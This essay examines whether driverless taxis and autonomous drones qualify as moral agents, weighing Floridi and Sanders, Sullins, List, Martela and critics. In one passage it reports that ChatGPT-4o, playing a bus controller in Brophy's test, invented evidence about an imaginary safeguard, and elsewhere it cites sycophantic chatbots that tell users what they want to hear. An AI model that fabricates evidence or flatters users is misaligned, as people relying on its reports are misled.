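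Most of the weapons are even further from passing. A munition that blows itself up can't learn from its first attack. Its makers can, so drones launched late in a year-long campaign against a city may behave differently from earlier ones. A ship's gun that corrected its aim by tracking its own shots would look adaptable during a burst of fire, but only to an observer who didn't know that it was following a fixed rule.

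A weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field would meet all three conditions. If Lundgren and Wood are right that such a weapon would be illegal, no army could lawfully use the weapons that most clearly qualify as moral agents under this test.

### One fatal error in millions of journeys

Floridi and Sanders also use the test to classify moral agents as good or evil. Under their rule, an observer sets a threshold on the features visible at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

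Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 26 million a year. If the threshold forbids killing a pedestrian through a driving error, one such death would make the agent evil, even if every other ride that year went well. The same rule would make a nurse evil for one fatal mistake in a 40-year career.

Floridi and Sanders could accept this and reply that "evil" in their theory assigns no blame and means only that an agent has crossed a threshold. But a fleet that killed one person would then get the same label as a fleet that killed a thousand, so the label would be of little use to a regulator. They could also define the threshold by the risk of a maneuver instead of its outcome. A taxi that took a tiny, reasonable risk and was unlucky would then remain good.

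Their full definition is less strict because it includes a *tolerance*. As Floridi restates it, a formula turns what the observer can measure into a number, and the agent is good if that number stays within a limit agreed in advance. He finds it more realistic to allow a spam filter a fixed percentage of errors than to call it bad for misfiling a single message. For a taxi, the number might be deaths per 100 million miles.

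This avoids the absurd verdict, but percentages suit email better than traffic, because safe trips don't make up for a death the way a filter's good record makes up for a lost message. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and Floridi says that people do so by ethical judgment. The tolerance is therefore much like S, the number in the cyclist example that set how much delay a collision was worth.

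It also matters whether the limit applies to each car or to the whole fleet. If Waymo has about 3,600 cars, each provides roughly 7,200 rides a year. If each car is judged separately, one involved in a fatal error would be evil and the rest would be good, although they all run the same software.

There may be no agreed limit for weapons. The people who sent a drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and the people who lived near it would be very unlikely to agree on one.

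### Accountable but not responsible

For Floridi, an agent is *accountable* for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action. To be *responsible*, and so open to praise or blame, it must also have the right intentions. His example is Oedipus, who killed his father unknowingly while trying to avoid doing so, and was therefore the source of the evil but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog is likewise the source of something good, although for the dog the search is a game. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable if it met the three conditions, but people could blame it only if it also had a mental life.

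"Source" would have been a clearer word here than "accountable", which usually implies that someone can be made to answer for what happened. Floridi sometimes uses the usual meaning himself. He writes that the parents of an adult serial killer may be responsible for how he turned out but aren't accountable, since they won't go to prison. That reason depends on the usual meaning, because courts don't imprison people merely for being the source of a death.

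The distinction is still useful because investigators can identify what has to be stopped or changed before anyone has settled who is to blame. Floridi hopes that people will then feel less pressure to find a human culprit no matter what. He still holds designers responsible for what they build.

He proposes sanctions for machines that parallel those for people. The mildest is to monitor and modify the machine, the next is to disconnect it from other systems, and the most severe is to delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already do much the same when they repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. He compares these measures to raising the banks of a river that floods, and doesn't regard them as punishment.

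He adds that if all copies of a program behave alike, a reason to sanction one is a reason to sanction them all. Waymo's response to flooding is consistent with this, since the company withdrew its whole San Antonio service and changed the software. Once a munition has destroyed itself, only its design can still be sanctioned.

### Purpose, intention, freedom and responsibility

Floridi considers four things a machine might lack, one of which is purpose. He argues that anyone who thinks moral agents must have goals can add goal-directed behavior to the conditions, and many machines will still meet them. A self-driving taxi heading for an address behaves in a goal-directed way, no matter who chose the address.

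On intention, he argues that nobody can observe another agent's mental states directly, so a test should rely on what people can observe. In his view, whether an agent meant to do something matters only later, when people ask whether it was responsible. This isn't very convincing, because juries infer intentions from behavior all the time. And if intentions are hard to detect, we should be unsure whether something is a moral agent, but we still have no reason to drop the requirement that moral agents have intentions.

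Floridi argues that artificial agents are already free in the sense that matters, since they aren't deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The taxi behind the cyclist would have passed her if its estimate of the risk had been lower. But Floridi says that agents could have chosen differently *because* they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable, so his argument is weaker for a machine that isn't adaptable.

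Floridi thinks only the objection about responsibility has real force. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app, but replies that moral evaluation covers more than praise and blame, since parents judge what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. That is true, and it is why the child in the earlier table counts as a moral agent "in part." But parents correct a toddler partly so that she will come to understand why hitting is wrong, while engineers can retrain a taxi without hoping that it will understand anything. Floridi anticipates that critics will treat children as a special case, so he offers the example of a rescue dog instead. But most people would call the dog's work good without thinking that the dog had done the right thing.

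### Does the test let in too much?

A traffic light that learns when rush hour comes meets all three conditions for an observer who can't see its program. If its timing can cause a crash, it is a moral agent by this test, and many people would take that as a refutation of the test.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that the theory reduces moral agency to functions. They say that a program that screens job applicants may make decisions with serious moral consequences, but that this doesn't show that it understands justice or harm. They distinguish behavior, which any mechanism can produce, from action, which must come from mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Brey (2014) instead calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", so that he can acknowledge that artifacts matter morally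 without classing them as agents.

Floridi's best reply is that the label implies little. Calling the traffic light a moral agent means only that it is a source of harm that people can evaluate and correct, and nobody has to blame it or grant it rights. The test also excludes a lot. He says that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, aren't agents at any level. But the less the label implies, the less it differs from Brey's "moral factor", which seems to describe the traffic light just as well and is less likely to mislead.

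### Can the observer choose the answer?

A company can support calling its car a moral agent by describing only the behavior a bystander sees, and a critic can dispute this by describing how the car is engineered. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too artificial and simple to capture it. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object to making moral agency depend on the chosen level.

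Floridi replies that people always choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose, which rules out arbitrary choices. Someone deciding whether to cross in front of a taxi needs to know how it behaves, and its program code would not help.

He is less persuasive when he argues that most modern software should be analysed at the level that leaves out the code, because its users can't read the code. By that reasoning, a car could stop being a moral agent on the day its maker published the software, even though publication wouldn't change anything the car had done.

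Neural networks give him a better defense. He notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, couldn't explain its play in chess terms. Engineers who can read every setting in a driving network may still have to run it in simulation to find out what it will do, so examining a system's internals doesn't always explain more than observing its behavior. But a network can be hard to understand without being adaptable, because its settings can be fixed.

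### The view from the designer's desk

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of a machine with the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the machine does. If the machine can't modify its table, the designer's view reveals a difference between it and a human being. They conclude that such a machine isn't a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behavior. They then consider a machine that can modify its entire table and has counterparts of learning and intention, and argue that its designer still has a strong moral responsibility even if the machine meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

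A self-driving taxi between updates is close to their first machine, except that it uses a trained network instead of a table. The ship's gun and the radar-seeking munition are also close to that machine.

Floridi can agree with much of this. He also holds that designers stay responsible, so the claim about the second machine doesn't contradict him. His treatment of Menace implies that a machine with a fixed rule isn't an agent to someone who can see the rule. But he denies that the designer's view should settle whether a machine is an agent. If tracing behavior to a designer were enough to rule out moral agency, he argues, neuroscience might one day show that humans aren't moral agents either. Whether human upbringing is anything like programming needs a fuller treatment. The comparison also does little to support counting the taxi as a moral agent. A human driver's brain may follow fixed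 laws, but her experiences on the road change how she drives, whereas the taxi doesn't change how it drives in response to what happens during a trip.

### Ten criteria and an imaginary bus

One might answer the complaint that three conditions are too few by adding more. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes ten conditions for systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They are moral concordance (acting in line with widely accepted norms), context sensitivity, normative integrity (keeping to a set of values), metaethical awareness (recognizing reasonable disagreement), systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility (being open to correction), partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination.

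Brophy assumes that these systems have no moral agency, and his conditions cover when they simulate it well enough for people to deploy them. Still, his list shows what a richer test of behavior might contain. Its corrigibility condition requires that people be able to change a machine's rules, whereas Floridi and Sanders require that the machine's own interactions be able to change them. Waymo's taxis do much better on corrigibility than on Floridi and Sanders's requirement.

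To test his criteria, Brophy had OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o play the decision-making system of an autonomous public bus. In one scenario, a passenger in a wheelchair was waiting at a snowy, badly lit stop, and the model's response was to have the bus wait for up to 120 seconds instead of the usual 60 to 75. In another, the brakes failed and the bus had to swerve toward either five jaywalking students or a woman with a stroller in a marked pedestrian zone. The model's response was to hit the students, with the justification that people who break traffic rules accept more risk. Brophy's own sample explanation for this case prioritizes minimizing casualties, which favors the opposite choice. He requires only that a decision be one that people could defend, so perhaps either would pass.

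The results are weak evidence of moral competence. Brophy had given the model the section of his paper that explains the criteria, and each prompt named the criteria to demonstrate. After each of the first five scenarios, the model listed exactly those criteria. Its answers also included made-up evidence. When asked about an attempt to hijack the imaginary bus, it wrote that a second safeguard, also imaginary, had detected the attack "within 3.2 seconds".

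Brophy acknowledges that a model that describes a good decision might not carry it out. He also accepts explanations that don't reveal how a system reached its decision, as long as they justify it well, and calls them "sound confabulation." Such an explanation may be enough for a review board deciding whether a policy is defensible, but it won't show that the bus acted for the reason given. In experiments, Manalu and colleagues found only a weak link between what driving models write and where they steer.

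### Floridi's later emphasis on mixed systems

In 2013 Floridi still held that some artificial agents are moral agents, though many aren't. But he had come to think that "the real challenge" lay in combinations of people and machines. His examples include a driver with her car and its GPS, a tank with its computerized weapons and crew of four, and an international bank. He writes that moral actions increasingly come from systems much larger than a single person.

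Floridi's later view fits the Austin school-bus incident better than a judgment about the car alone would. The car queried a remote assistant about the bus, and the assistant answered wrongly. Neither would have produced the outcome alone. If the car and the assistant together were the source of the action, then on this view the moral agent included a human being.

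## Tests based on how the behaviour is best explained: Sullins's three questions and functional free will

Waymo's taxis failed Floridi and Sanders's test because they don't change their own rules during a trip. The philosophers John Sullins, Christian List and Frank Martela look instead at how we explain a machine's behaviour, and don't require it to learn. If we can't explain its behaviour well without mentioning goals, they think we can attribute goals to it. List and Martela take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Sullins reasons in much the same way.

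### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics, for instance to predict where a dropped stone will land. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended. This is how most people predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, though few could explain how it works. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. A pedestrian takes this stance when she steps in front of a slowing car because she thinks the driver has seen her and doesn't want to hit her.

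One can take the intentional stance toward almost anything. Dennett joked that a lectern might believe it stood at the center of the civilized world and want to stay there. That description is useless, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Dennett's criterion is that an intentional system must be "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List 2024, *Can AI systems have free will?*), meaning that the stance has to yield many predictions that would otherwise be hard to make.

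Col. Minaiev took the intentional stance toward the Zaporizhzhia drone when he said that machines were making decisions to strike, while Kushnikov took the design stance when he called it a preprogrammed tool. We can predict from either description that the drone will fly at propane tanks. The tests depend on whether Minaiev's description explains anything that Kushnikov's leaves out.

### Sullins's three questions

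Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He starts from the usual picture of technology, in which a user harms a victim with a tool and we blame the user. Guide dogs don't fit this picture, because they are a technology in his broad sense, bred and trained for a purpose, yet we praise the dog as well as the trainer. He thinks some robots are more like a guide dog than a hammer, though he didn't expect any robot in the near future to match the dog's mental abilities.

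He asks three questions about a robot, and if the answer to all of them is yes, it is a moral agent.

*Is it significantly autonomous?* Sullins uses "autonomous" as engineers do, to mean that no other agent directly controls the robot. A remotely operated machine fails this test because its operator does the thinking. The better a robot is at achieving its goals, the more agency he is willing to ascribe to it.

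*Is its behavior intentional?* The behavior counts as intentional if it is too complex to explain without everyday talk of an intention, or at least a predisposition, to do good or harm.

*Is it in a position of responsibility?* The answer is yes only if we can't make sense of the robot's behavior without assuming that it has a responsibility to someone. Sullins's example is a robot nurse whose behavior makes sense only if we assume it believes it has a duty to care for its patients.

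Sullins says that such beliefs can be "merely apparent" and that the robot needn't be conscious. He doesn't require free will in any strong sense either, since he doubts that humans have it. But we must need to describe the robot as having intentions and duties in order to explain its behaviour. For example, a sensor that detects the drop fully explains why a robot vacuum stops at the top of the stairs, so we don't need to describe the vacuum as careful, though it may look careful.

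### Putting the questions to a taxi and a drone

A driverless taxi is autonomous in Sullins's sense for most of a ride. He excludes a robot while it is acting as a remote-controlled one, so the Santa Monica taxi arguably stopped qualifying when a remote assistant directed it to the curb. The Austin car is harder to classify, because its remote assistant supplied a fact and the software did the driving.

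If the taxi finds a street closed and takes another, the simplest explanation is that it has the goal of reaching the rider's address. But Sullins asks about an intention to do good or harm, and trying to reach an address is neither. Braking for a child is a better candidate. "It was trying not to hit her" explains why the taxi braked, and would also explain why it swerved or waited on another occasion. But a taxi also tries not to hit traffic cones. To credit it with something like concern for people, we would want to see it treat people differently from cones, for example by accepting damage to itself to spare a pedestrian.

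The intentional stance also helps describe what went wrong in the Cruise crash. The natural explanation is that the car was trying to get out of traffic and didn't "know" that a woman was underneath it. This explanation doesn't require an intention to harm her.

The question about responsibility is the hardest for the taxi. It does a job that carries duties when a person does it. But we can explain its stopping for a school bus either by a belief that it owes something to the children or by a rule about stop arms, and the rule is simpler. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the rule doesn't apply, as when children are getting off a bus whose signals are broken. If a taxi stopped there too, and did the right thing in many other situations that its makers hadn't prepared it for, a belief about duty would start to help explain its behaviour. We don't need such a belief to explain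 anything in the Santa Monica or Austin incident.

According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous once its operators had launched it. It also seems a better candidate than the taxi for having an intention, because its aim was destructive. It is natural to say "It was trying to blow up the propane tanks and hit a wall", but we can instead say just that it followed a route, looked for something that matched the types of target in its code and steered toward it.

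Nothing in the reports suggests that the drone behaved as if it owed anything to anyone. A weapon with Arkin's ethics module might do better. If it broke off attacks whenever civilians came near the target, and did so in ways its designers hadn't spelled out, we might find its behaviour hard to explain without mentioning a duty to the civilians. Being responsible for people's safety in the ordinary sense isn't enough to pass this test, since a ship's crew depend for their lives on the hull as well as on the defensive gun.

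### Guard dogs and agents "of a sort"

Sullins didn't think any robot of 2006 was a full moral agent. He wrote that a machine that met the standard of his robot nurse was "not something that is currently on offer". But he concluded that even the modest robots of the time were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

He proposed treating machines used in policing and war the way we treat guard dogs. The most important moral question is then whether to own and use one at all, and its owners and operators deserve most of the praise or blame for what it does. When a guard dog bites a child, people ask who let it loose, and in Zaporizhzhia they would likewise ask who sent a drone with those target categories to a gas station in a city. The comparison fits the manufacturer less well, because the drone's makers chose the types of target, whereas a dog's owner usually didn't decide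 what it would attack.

Sullins requires a yes to all three questions, but while discussing intention he writes that a machine is a moral agent if its actions are morally harmful or beneficial and seem "deliberate and calculated." The drone might qualify by that sentence alone, without any apparent sense of duty. Sullins may have been taking the other two conditions for granted, but more likely he had degrees of moral agency in mind, since he contrasts agents "of a sort" with "robust" ones and says a machine that falls short of the robot nurse may still have agency and intentionality.

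On that reading, the taxi and the drone may be agents of the lower grade. But Sullins gives this grade more moral status than Moor gives his weaker agents, who have no rights. He says that machines with autonomy and intentionality deserve moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy them or interfere with what they do. This is a strange claim to make about a munition designed to blow itself up. Air defense crews would have a good reason to shoot it down, but few people would think they needed one for the munition's sake.

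### List's conditions for free will

Sullins left free will aside. List argues that an AI system could have it, as long as free will doesn't mean a power to break the laws of nature. He proposes three conditions. The system must have *intentional agency*, which means it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, which means it could do more than one thing. It must also have *causal control*, which means its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

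He points out that judges draw similar distinctions. They hold someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm caused while sleepwalking, and they don't ask whether that person could have broken the laws of physics.

For List, an intentional explanation only makes sense if the agent had alternatives. To explain someone's vote, a political scientist assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of some goal and picked one. Investigators likewise assume that a self-driving car had alternatives when they ask why it drove through a junction rather than stopping.

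List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even though its exact state at one moment fixes what it does at the next, because the exact state is the wrong level for talking about choices. Suppose a car is approaching a yellow light at 30 mph, has detected the light and is heading for the airport. That description fits some cases in which the car stops and others in which it carries on. Both options are therefore open at the level where we talk about beliefs and goals, although the precise sensor readings, which belong to a finer level of description, determine which one the car takes.

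This makes it rather easy for something to have alternatives. Any rough description leaves several outcomes open, but "a storm is approaching the coast" doesn't give the storm a choice about where to land. List avoids attributing choices to storms by counting only the options of something we have good reason to treat as an agent. So a skeptic about machines will probably want to dispute intentional agency, because anyone who grants it has granted the alternatives too.

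### Control, and the car behind the cyclist

According to List, an intention causally controls an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises his arm because he means to vote yes. He would have kept his arm down if he hadn't meant to vote yes, and he would still have raised it with the same intention if he had sat in a different chair.

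The invented car that came up behind a cyclist meets this test. When S, the weight on collisions, is 1,000,000, waiting and passing score the same if the risk of passing is 8 in 1,000,000. The car therefore waits whenever it estimates a higher risk, whether the reason is a narrow road, a wet surface or a wobbling cyclist. If the estimate drops far enough, the car passes, and if the road changes but the estimate doesn't, the car does the same as before. The estimate plays the role of a belief, and it controls the maneuver better than any particular set of pixels, because many different images lead to the same estimate.

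The written reasons that some driving models produce do worse on this test, because Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of those reasons barely changed the path. These models may still have other internal states that meet List's condition.

List also considers an objection from Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who thinks we should see such machines as partners in human-robot collaborations, because people start and supervise what they do. A self-driving car, for example, does nothing until someone gives it a destination. List answers that the car can have free will during the drive and be on standby the rest of the time, a bit like a hibernating animal. He adds that some machines could take the initiative for much longer, such as an imagined military drone that guards a coastline and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. The radar-seeking munition also waits,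 but it can respond only to kinds of signal that its users have specified.

A machine that met all three conditions might still not be a moral agent in List's sense. He treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral cognition. He says animals arguably lack moral cognition, so on his account a dog that chooses between two paths in a park could have free will without being a moral agent. He doesn't think free will requires consciousness.

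### Voyager and Spitenik

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some machines already meet List's conditions. He limits the claim to what he calls *functional* free will, which an entity has if observers must ascribe free will to it to understand and predict its behaviour. He doesn't claim that the machines are conscious or that they have *physical* free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

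His argument concerns agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and a way of acting. Such an agent, he says, creates goals for itself, breaks them into concrete plans and adjusts its tactics to what it senses. His two examples are Voyager, a real program released in 2023 that plays the building and exploration game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. In his view, the "best (and only viable)" way to explain what either does is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

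Voyager illustrates the argument. Its developers gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. The language model proposes a next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, based on what the character is carrying and what is nearby. It then writes a short program to do the task, runs it in the game and revises it if the game returns an error. Programs that work go into a library for later use. An observer could read the code to find out why the character was digging, but "it needs stone for a pickaxe" would be a quicker and better explanation. That explanation would also help predict what the character will do if the first place it digs contains no stone.

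Aalto University's press release, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, extended the claim to self-driving cars and stated that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself." The paper's argument is about generative agents with functional free will and doesn't establish either point. In the same release, Martela called free will one of the key conditions for moral responsibility, but not a sufficient one.

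Martela was clearer about blame in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, where he also used the example of a dog. If a dog attacks a child, he said, we blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. Likewise, we can blame a drone, "but the developer still carries the main responsibility." Sullins takes a similar view of guard dogs, but he names owners and operators rather than the developer. It isn't obvious, though, that people *blame* dogs. Someone who scolds a dog usually wants to change its future behaviour, and scolding can't change the behaviour of a drone that has already exploded.

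### How close real machines come to Spitenik

In its press release, Aalto University said Spitenik has the cognitive abilities of today's drones. That is doubtful if Spitenik is supposed to work like Voyager. Small drones that recognize a vehicle and steer toward it don't need a language model, and the reports from Zaporizhzhia don't mention one.

One claim describes a more independent weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarizing a New Scientist report, says that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters toward the front line near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died in the mission, which the journal calls a one-off. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* discusses what appears to be the same mission and attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur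 who now works with a drone startup. The systems Smith had examined earlier still needed a person to choose the target. A manufacturer has an interest in making its product sound capable, so the claim needs independent support.

The table compares these machines with Martela's description of a generative agent.

| Machine | Creates goals for itself? | Breaks goals into plans? | Adjusts its tactics to what it senses? |
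|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Yes, within an aim its developers set | Yes, by writing programs | Yes; it revises programs that fail |
| Driverless taxi | No; the rider and the company set them | In part; it plans maneuvers along a route | Yes, many times during a trip |
| Drone that has lost its link | No | No | Only by steering |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | No; it picked a target from set types | Nothing reported beyond a route and a target | By steering; nothing more reported |
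| Bakhmut quadcopters, on the maker's account | No; they had orders to destroy everything | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The Bakhmut drones had fewer human decisions behind each strike than the others, but this doesn't make them more like Spitenik. An assassin like Spitenik has to find one particular person, so it may have to work out where he is likely to be and what to do if he isn't there. Planning of this kind makes us want to talk about beliefs and goals. A drone ordered to destroy everything has much less need for such plans. A weapon can therefore become more dangerous and less supervised while giving us less reason to treat it as an agent.

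The taxi is harder to judge. It must get into the left lane before it turns left at a junction, and one could call that a sub-goal, but it follows from the map and the destination. Voyager's choice to make a pickaxe next, rather than look for food, doesn't follow from its general aim in the same way. Waymo does use a language model, but only to pass hints to the faster system that plans the car's path.

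List's conditions don't require a machine to create its own goals, so a self-driving taxi that doesn't create its own could still meet them. Martela's examples give little support for that conclusion, because they are machines that choose their own tasks, which makes their behaviour hard to explain without goals. Extending his argument to the taxi requires showing that its driving is also hard to explain without goals.

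### Chess computers and heat-seeking missiles

It is often easy to explain a machine in both ways. A heat-seeking missile seems to want to hit an airplane. When the airplane turns, the missile turns after it, and when the pilot releases a burning flare, an older missile may "mistake" the flare for the engine. But engineers can explain all this with a simple steering rule:

turning rate = N × rate of change in the direction of the heat source

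N is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction of the heat source stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile is on course to hit it, so the rule only has to correct changes in that direction. The rule also predicts the missile's failure with the flare better than the intentional description does. Someone who knew only that the missile "wanted" to hit the airplane would expect it to ignore the flare, and would afterward have to attribute a false belief to the missile to explain why it didn't.

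The drone that has lost its link works much like this missile but follows an image instead of heat. We can say that it is determined to reach the truck its pilot chose, but we don't need to say so to explain what it does. The ship's gun is similar. Both weapons fail the test if we may ascribe goals only to machines that we can't explain well without them.

List thinks that ascribing free will to a chess computer would over-interpret the machine. We can describe it as considering its legal moves and choosing the best, but it works equally well, and may be simpler, to describe it as a device with a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next. He says the same about a thermostat, which we could describe as "choosing" to turn on the heating because it "believes" that the room is too cold.

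Dennett used the chess computer to make nearly the opposite point. A person playing against a good program can't work out its moves from its rule, because she would have to run the program in her head. She can best predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. List concedes in a footnote that his fixed rule may not eliminate choice entirely, because stating the rule may require mentioning what the program is trying to maximize. The two philosophers also use slightly different tests. Dennett asks whether the intentional stance is useful for prediction, which it is for the chess computer, whereas List asks whether it gives a better explanation than any available alternative, which he thinks it does not.

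A taxi's status therefore depends on how its software works. The invented car behind the cyclist met List's condition for control but fails his comparison, because one line of arithmetic explains its behavior. No one could write down such a line for a trained driving network. List says that if a system is so complex that explanations without goals become "practically infeasible", we could ascribe free will to it as we do to humans. Waymo's software combines trained networks with an explicit safety check, which puts it somewhere between these two cases. We can explain a blocked maneuver by the limit it would have broken, but "it was waiting for a gap" may be the best explanation we have for why the car hung back at a junction.

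One may object that this makes free will depend on our ignorance, much as Floridi's appeal to code that users can't read made moral agency depend on it. List can reply that a good low-level explanation doesn't always replace a high-level one. Software engineers know how microchips work and still talk about applications, because the patterns they care about appear at that level. But List then needs another reason to exclude the chess computer, whose fixed rule is also a lower-level description of something that looks like choosing. That reason can't be complexity alone, since chess programs can be extremely complex.

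Flexibility might be a better reason. The missile and the chess computer each pursue one aim in one narrow kind of situation. A taxi has to trade off speed, comfort, law and safety among people who react to it, and the same few ascriptions ("it has seen her", "it is waiting for a gap") explain its behaviour across a very wide range of streets. The taxi is therefore much more flexible than the missile, but much less flexible than Voyager or a dog, neither of which needs someone else to choose its next task.

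### From a useful description to real goals

If the taxi's behaviour is best explained in terms of goals, does the taxi have goals, or is it only convenient to talk as if it did?

For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts usefully and on a large scale is an intentional system by definition, and there is nothing further to find out. Many people find this too easy because it seems to make a machine's goals depend on the observer. To get around this, List treats a successful explanation as evidence that a machine has goals, not as what having goals consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but they don't think it exists only in their explanations.

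List's version is more plausible, but evidence can be outweighed. The gravity comparison works because no rival theory explains the same motions equally well, whereas a machine's behaviour often has another explanation that is just as good. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* gives the example of chatbots that agree with whatever the user believes. We could take the intentional stance and say that the chatbot has worked out what the user would like to hear, but we could also take the design stance and say that its training rewarded agreeable answers. Both explanations are useful, and the success of the first doesn't show that the second is incomplete. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends the intentional stance as the best explanatory tool available for language models, and notes that researchers already use its vocabulary in their experiments. That supports using the vocabulary,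 but it doesn't show that the resulting descriptions are true.

*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that anyone judging whether a system is an agent must consider its architecture as well as its behavior. The taxi's architecture strengthens the case that it has beliefs. Waymo's software keeps an explicit list of the objects around the car, so when we say that the car "knows" a child is ahead, we can point to an internal record of the child that the planning software uses, and don't have to infer the belief from behavior alone. But the missile also has an internal signal for the direction of the heat source, so a state that tracks something in the world can't be enough by itself to show that a machine has a belief.

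Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a system isn't an agent just because it is useful to treat it as one. He doesn't discuss Martela, but Martela's argument depends on this inference. The intentional stance, Keshet says, explains how we anticipate a system but doesn't show that its states mean anything to the system itself. He is writing about transformer-based models, the type behind most chatbots, which produce text by drawing each next word, or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. He argues that drawing at random isn't choosing.

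List agrees with the point about randomness, so it doesn't damage his position. On his account, whether an agent has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it, so even a perfectly predictable agent can have them. He says he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants and his friends can predict this, but the choice is still his.

Keshet's point about meaning is more serious. He compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because its reading has meaning only for us. If he is right, a taxi's record of a child also has meaning only for us, however much it helps us explain why the taxi braked.

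The Austin school-bus incident doesn't quite fit this contrast. The car received a false answer to its question and drove on. Its software seems to have handled the answer as its designers intended, so "it acted on false information" describes the case better than "it malfunctioned", which is what we would say of a broken thermometer. Keshet could reply that the information was false only for the people who designed the question and read the answer. He would then have to explain what more the car would need for its states to mean something to it. He suggests that grounding in sensory experience of the world matters, and language models trained only on text lack it. A taxi with cameras, radar and lidar has at least some of what he asks for, although he doubts that adding images or sound to a language model has so far been enough.

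## The objection that humans set the goals, and the reply that genes set ours

Keshet doubted that a taxi's record of a child means anything to the taxi. A more common objection is that people set the taxi's goals. A company decided that the car should avoid pedestrians and a rider decided that it should go to the airport, so it seems odd to credit the car with what it does on the way. The roboticist Alan Winfield, quoted in Hutt (2016), calls an ethical robot an "ethical zombie" that behaves well "not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to do so."

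The objection runs as follows:

1. People set the goals of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.
2. If someone or something outside an agent set its goals, it is not a moral agent.
3. Therefore, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are not moral agents.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Waymo and its riders set the taxi's goals, and according to the Ukrainian account, the makers and operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone set its goals. Premise 2 is a much stronger claim, because it covers anything that could have goals, including people.

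### PERI and the globe

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, illustrated the objection with a laboratory robot called PERI. As Sullins describes it, PERI either holds on to a globe, which represents a morally good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. A program written by people determines which it does. Simon's student essay, *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, mentions a second version in which PERI followed a human-built theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules.

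Bringsjord argues that adding a random element to PERI's program wouldn't make it free. If the program drew a number and dropped the globe whenever the number was even, the programmers could no longer predict what PERI would do, but chance would determine the act and PERI still wouldn't have chosen it. That seems right. Even List, who thinks machines can have free will, agrees that randomness isn't choice.

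The demonstration illustrates premise 1 and rules out one way of avoiding it, but it doesn't support premise 2, because watching PERI drop a globe doesn't show whether an agent could follow a program and still do wrong. Joseph Emile Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Bringsjord's about theorem provers. Nadeau held that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only an agent running on a strictly logical prover can do this. Human brains don't work that way, so in his view robots of this kind would be the first free agents on earth.

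### The genetics reply

Sullins answers Bringsjord by arguing that people are no better off than PERI. Socialization, he says, is a kind of programming through memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. Human beliefs, goals and desires come from culture, environment, education and brain chemistry, among other things. If goals from outside rule out moral agency, they rule it out for everyone:

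1. Genes, upbringing and culture set the goals of human beings.
2. If someone or something outside an agent set its goals, it is not a moral agent.
3. Therefore, human beings are not moral agents.

Most people are far more confident that adults can do wrong than that premise 2 is true. If they accept that genes, upbringing and culture set human goals, they should give up premise 2, which the objection to machines depends on. This is the *genetics reply*, although genes don't appear in Sullins's own list. He compares a robot's programmers to parents, who help shape their children's moral decisions but aren't the only cause of them.

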